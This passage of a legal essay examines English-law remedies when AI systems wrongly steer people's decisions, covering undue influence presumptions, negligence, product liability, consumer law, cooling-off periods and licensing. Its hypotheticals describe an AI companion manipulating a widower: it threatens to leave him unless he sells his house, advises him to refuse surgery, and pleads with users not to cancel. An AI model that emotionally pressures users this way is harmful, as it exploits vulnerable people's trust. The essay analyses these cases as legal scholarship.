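American figures are similar and vary widely by age. In Trust & Will's *Estate Planning Is Becoming a Must-Have Financial Advisor Service* (2026), a survey of 1,500 adults, 41% were comfortable using AI to create estate planning documents. This included 57% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 17% of baby boomers, who are mostly in their sixties and seventies. Trust & Will's *The Most Trusted Voice In Estate Planning* reports that 30% of Americans trusted AI for estate planning in 2026, up from 20% a year earlier.

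Trust & Will sells estate planning online, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. More importantly, these surveys measure what people would be willing to do, not how many have signed a will written by AI, let alone how many such wills misstate the person's wishes or result from influence. If most users are young, most disputes are probably decades away.

Buckles Law is more worried about badly drafted wills than about influence. A father may leave his house to one child without realising that, under his form of joint ownership, it passes automatically to the other owner. An AI system may use a term from another country's law that has no settled meaning in England. It also cannot supervise the signing, so the father might ask his daughter to witness the will, which would invalidate his gift to her.

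These drafting errors defeat what the person wanted. With undue influence, the will may say exactly what the widower asked for, and the dispute is about how he came to ask for it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine explaining the will's effect to him in plain words. If he would have said "that's not what I meant", the problem is drafting. If he would have said "yes, my son gets nothing", better drafting would only have made the companion's influence more effective. Judges can interpret a will and, in limited circumstances, correct it, but they will not rewrite a clear one because the result seems unfair.

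In Buckles Law's example, the possible influence comes from a person. A father asks his daughter to help him write his will with AI, and she types his instructions, tidies the wording and finds two neighbours to witness it. The will leaves her considerably more than her brothers. Her part in preparing it may be enough to make a court suspicious, and she may then have to show that her father knew and approved its contents. Her brothers don't need to prove coercion. But the rule applies only if a beneficiary helped to make the will, so it would not help the widower's son if the niece knew nothing about the will. The chat history might not settle whether a beneficiary was involved, since it would not show who was typing or who else was in the room.

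The son may have a claim that does not depend on undue influence. Under the Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975, certain relatives and dependants can ask a court for reasonable financial provision from the estate. For an adult child this generally means maintenance, so a son with a good salary might get little or nothing. A solicitor would normally ask about the family and warn the widower that such a claim was possible, whereas an AI system may draft a clause disinheriting the son without doing either.

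Reform is unlikely to arrive soon. *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction* (Rose, 2026) reported in November that ministers had not formally responded to the Law Commission's proposals after 17 months. A House of Lords committee had written to complain, though mainly about electronic wills, not undue influence.

### How many sound decisions a presumption would catch

Courts could try to help people like the widower by presuming undue influence whenever someone had confided in an AI system for months and then made a major decision on its advice. But the presumption could apply mostly to decisions that were not wrongly steered, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose people make 1,000,000 decisions with AI advice in a year, and AI systems wrongly steer 5,000 of them. Suppose also that the presumption applies to 80% of the wrongly steered decisions and 5% of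 the rest. It would then apply to 4,000 wrongly steered decisions and 49,750 others. Only about 7% of those 53,750 decisions would have been wrongly steered.

Now suppose the presumption also requires that the provider gained from the decision, and that this cuts the share of sound decisions it applies to from 5% to 0.1%, or 995 decisions. If it still applies to the same 4,000 wrongly steered decisions, they make up about 80% of all the decisions it applies to.

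| | No gain required | Gain required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly steered decisions caught | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Other decisions caught | 49,750 | 995 |
| Share of those caught that were wrongly steered | about 7% | about 80% |

The first rule performs badly because there are 199 sound decisions for every bad one. Although it catches most of the bad decisions and only one in 20 of the sound ones, most of the decisions it catches are sound. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

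The second result depends heavily on the assumption that requiring a gain loses none of the 4,000, which is true only if wrongly steered decisions nearly always benefit the provider. If only a quarter of them do, the rule catches 1,000 wrongly steered decisions along with the 995 others, so it is right about half the time. It also misses 4,000 people who needed help, including the widower.

The result also depends on how common wrongful steering is. If AI systems wrongly steered 500 decisions instead of 5,000, the rule that requires a gain would catch 400 of them and about 1,000 others, and the share of caught decisions that were wrongly steered would fall to 29%. Nobody has measured these rates. Most trials of AI advice measured whether people followed it, not whether it wrongly steered them.

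The other side can rebut a presumption, and an AI provider can do so fairly easily from its own records. But if the provider gained nothing, the person who must answer is likely to be the niece or the young couple, who have never seen the conversations and have no way to explain them. Under the first rule, about 12 people would have to defend a sound decision for every one who faced a good claim.

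A rule that is usually wrong can still be useful if it requires very little. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls assumed that only a small minority of wives were being wronged, yet he required banks to take precautions whenever a wife guaranteed her husband's debts. Because the precautions were modest, he set the threshold for them much lower than the one for inferring undue influence. A 7% chance that something is wrong would justify a letter or a few days' delay before a major decision, but not making a buyer prove that the seller had decided freely.

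Courts should therefore not presume undue influence from AI advice alone when the provider gained nothing. The widower could still prove undue influence without the presumption. If the transcript shows that he refused to sell for weeks while the companion told him every night that it would leave if he stayed in the house, he has good evidence of pressure. He would also need a legal ground for taking the house back from the couple.

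### Compensation for bad advice

A claim in negligence could compensate the widower for a decision that no court can undo. He would have to show that the provider owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused his loss, but he would not have to prove dependence or a gain to the provider. Someone who asked a chatbot a single question about stopping his heart medication, and had a stroke after a careless answer, might succeed without any relationship of influence.

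Lost wages are harder to recover than the cost of an injury. English courts generally compensate purely financial loss from bad advice only if the adviser assumed responsibility for the advice, so the provider's disclaimers could matter a lot. Unlike Mrs Osborn in *Hammond*, a provider would also have a complete defence if it had taken reasonable care.

Negligence also suits drafting errors better than undue influence does. In *White v Jones* (1995), the House of Lords let two daughters recover damages from a solicitor whose delay had deprived them of their legacies. If the widower's niece lost her legacy because an AI system used the wrong legal term, she could try the same argument against the provider. His son could not make that argument, because the widower meant to leave him nothing.

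Gordon-Tapiero (2025), in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, prefers product liability, which holds companies liable for defective products and missing warnings. Steigman (2026), in *Addictive by Design?*, would treat features that encourage addiction as design defects and require companies to warn users about emotional harm. Courts would gradually work out what makes a companion defective, and lawsuits would uncover information that legislators could use. Gordon-Tapiero thinks this would encourage safer design while letting users keep the benefits of companions.

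This approach is based on what the company built, so a user does not have to show that he trusted the companion more than his own judgement. It could cover a companion that made a man ill without persuading him to buy or sign anything. It is less useful to someone who resigned or sold a house too cheaply, because product liability traditionally covers injury and property damage, not bad bargains.

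Courts must also decide whether software is a product. Gordon-Tapiero thinks they can and should say that it is. Lawyers disagree about what the judge decided in the Garcia case against Character.AI. According to Berbari and Laws, she held that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about what its characters said. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says she let the claims proceed and left open whether the chatbot was a product.

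If other judges separate design from content, product liability may not cover the companion's advice to the widower to refuse surgery. He would have to base his claim on the training or missing safeguards that made such advice likely. If a court treats the companion as a service instead, he would have to show a duty of care and a breach, as Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains. An undue influence claim does not depend on how the law classifies the software, because it concerns the companion's words and their effect on him.

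Lawsuits over defective products also come only after someone has suffered harm. A Lawfare article therefore proposes combining them with safety review before release, as the United States does for medicines and medical devices.

### Rules that apply before anyone is harmed

Consumer law lets a regulator act without waiting for a user to sue. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans aggressive commercial practices, including exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking this ban. It could investigate a company whose AI companion sent thousands of users messages pleading with them not to cancel, even if each user lost only £20. But the practice must relate to the promotion or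 supply of a product, so the Act does not cover advice to resign or disinherit a son. Undue influence, by contrast, covers private gifts and sales in which no business took part.

A cooling-off period requires even less proof, because it lets everyone who makes a certain kind of decision change their mind. Nobody has to identify the people whom an AI system wrongly steered, which largely avoids the base-rate problem. UK consumers already have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, though not house sales. Parliament could give employees a similar right to withdraw a resignation within a week. This would help people who resigned after a bad night or a quarrel as well as those who followed a chatbot's advice. Most employers could wait a week before hiring a replacement.

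A cooling-off period is weak protection because the widower would spend it talking to the companion. It also cannot help when a patient needs treatment immediately, or when someone remains under the AI's influence for months. Rescission is better in such cases because the time limit for seeking it starts only when the influence ends.

In *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, Columbia law professor Huntington argues that legislators should look beyond particular transactions to the relationship itself. The state already regulates close relationships, supporting those that help people flourish and intervening in those that are abusive or neglectful. She thinks it has the same interests in relationships between people and AI companions, because users become attached and attachment makes them vulnerable.

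In an earlier draft of *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington accepted that consumer and tort law might provide some relief. She objected that they treated a companion as an ordinary product, although people do not use it the way they use presentation software. She acknowledged that the relationship is not reciprocal and that the user has only the illusion of being loved, but she starts from the user's experience because that is where the vulnerability lies.

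Her approach would cover a companion that criticised a user relentlessly or turned him against his friends, even if he never made a gift or signed a contract. It would also give the state a reason to support companions that help people, as New York's Office for the Aging already does by giving them to older residents for free. Undue influence law can do neither, because it applies only when there is a decision to set aside.

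Family law offers less guidance on what should happen to money or property. Many of its remedies, such as dividing a couple's assets or deciding where a child will live, assume that both parties are people. Huntington mostly borrows its more general ideas, including the need to correct an imbalance of power between companies and users. She also recognises that the public more readily accepts rules that protect children than rules that restrict adults, so the widower would have less protection than a teenager.

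Her most useful proposal for him is licensing. A human therapist needs qualifications and a licence, but companies have been able to sell companions for therapy without similar checks. A licensing body could require such a product to refer medical decisions to a doctor and to stop arguing when a user says he is thinking of refusing treatment. The rule could therefore help him before he decided about the operation. But it would have to cover companions that act as therapists in practice, or the provider could avoid it by calling the product entertainment.
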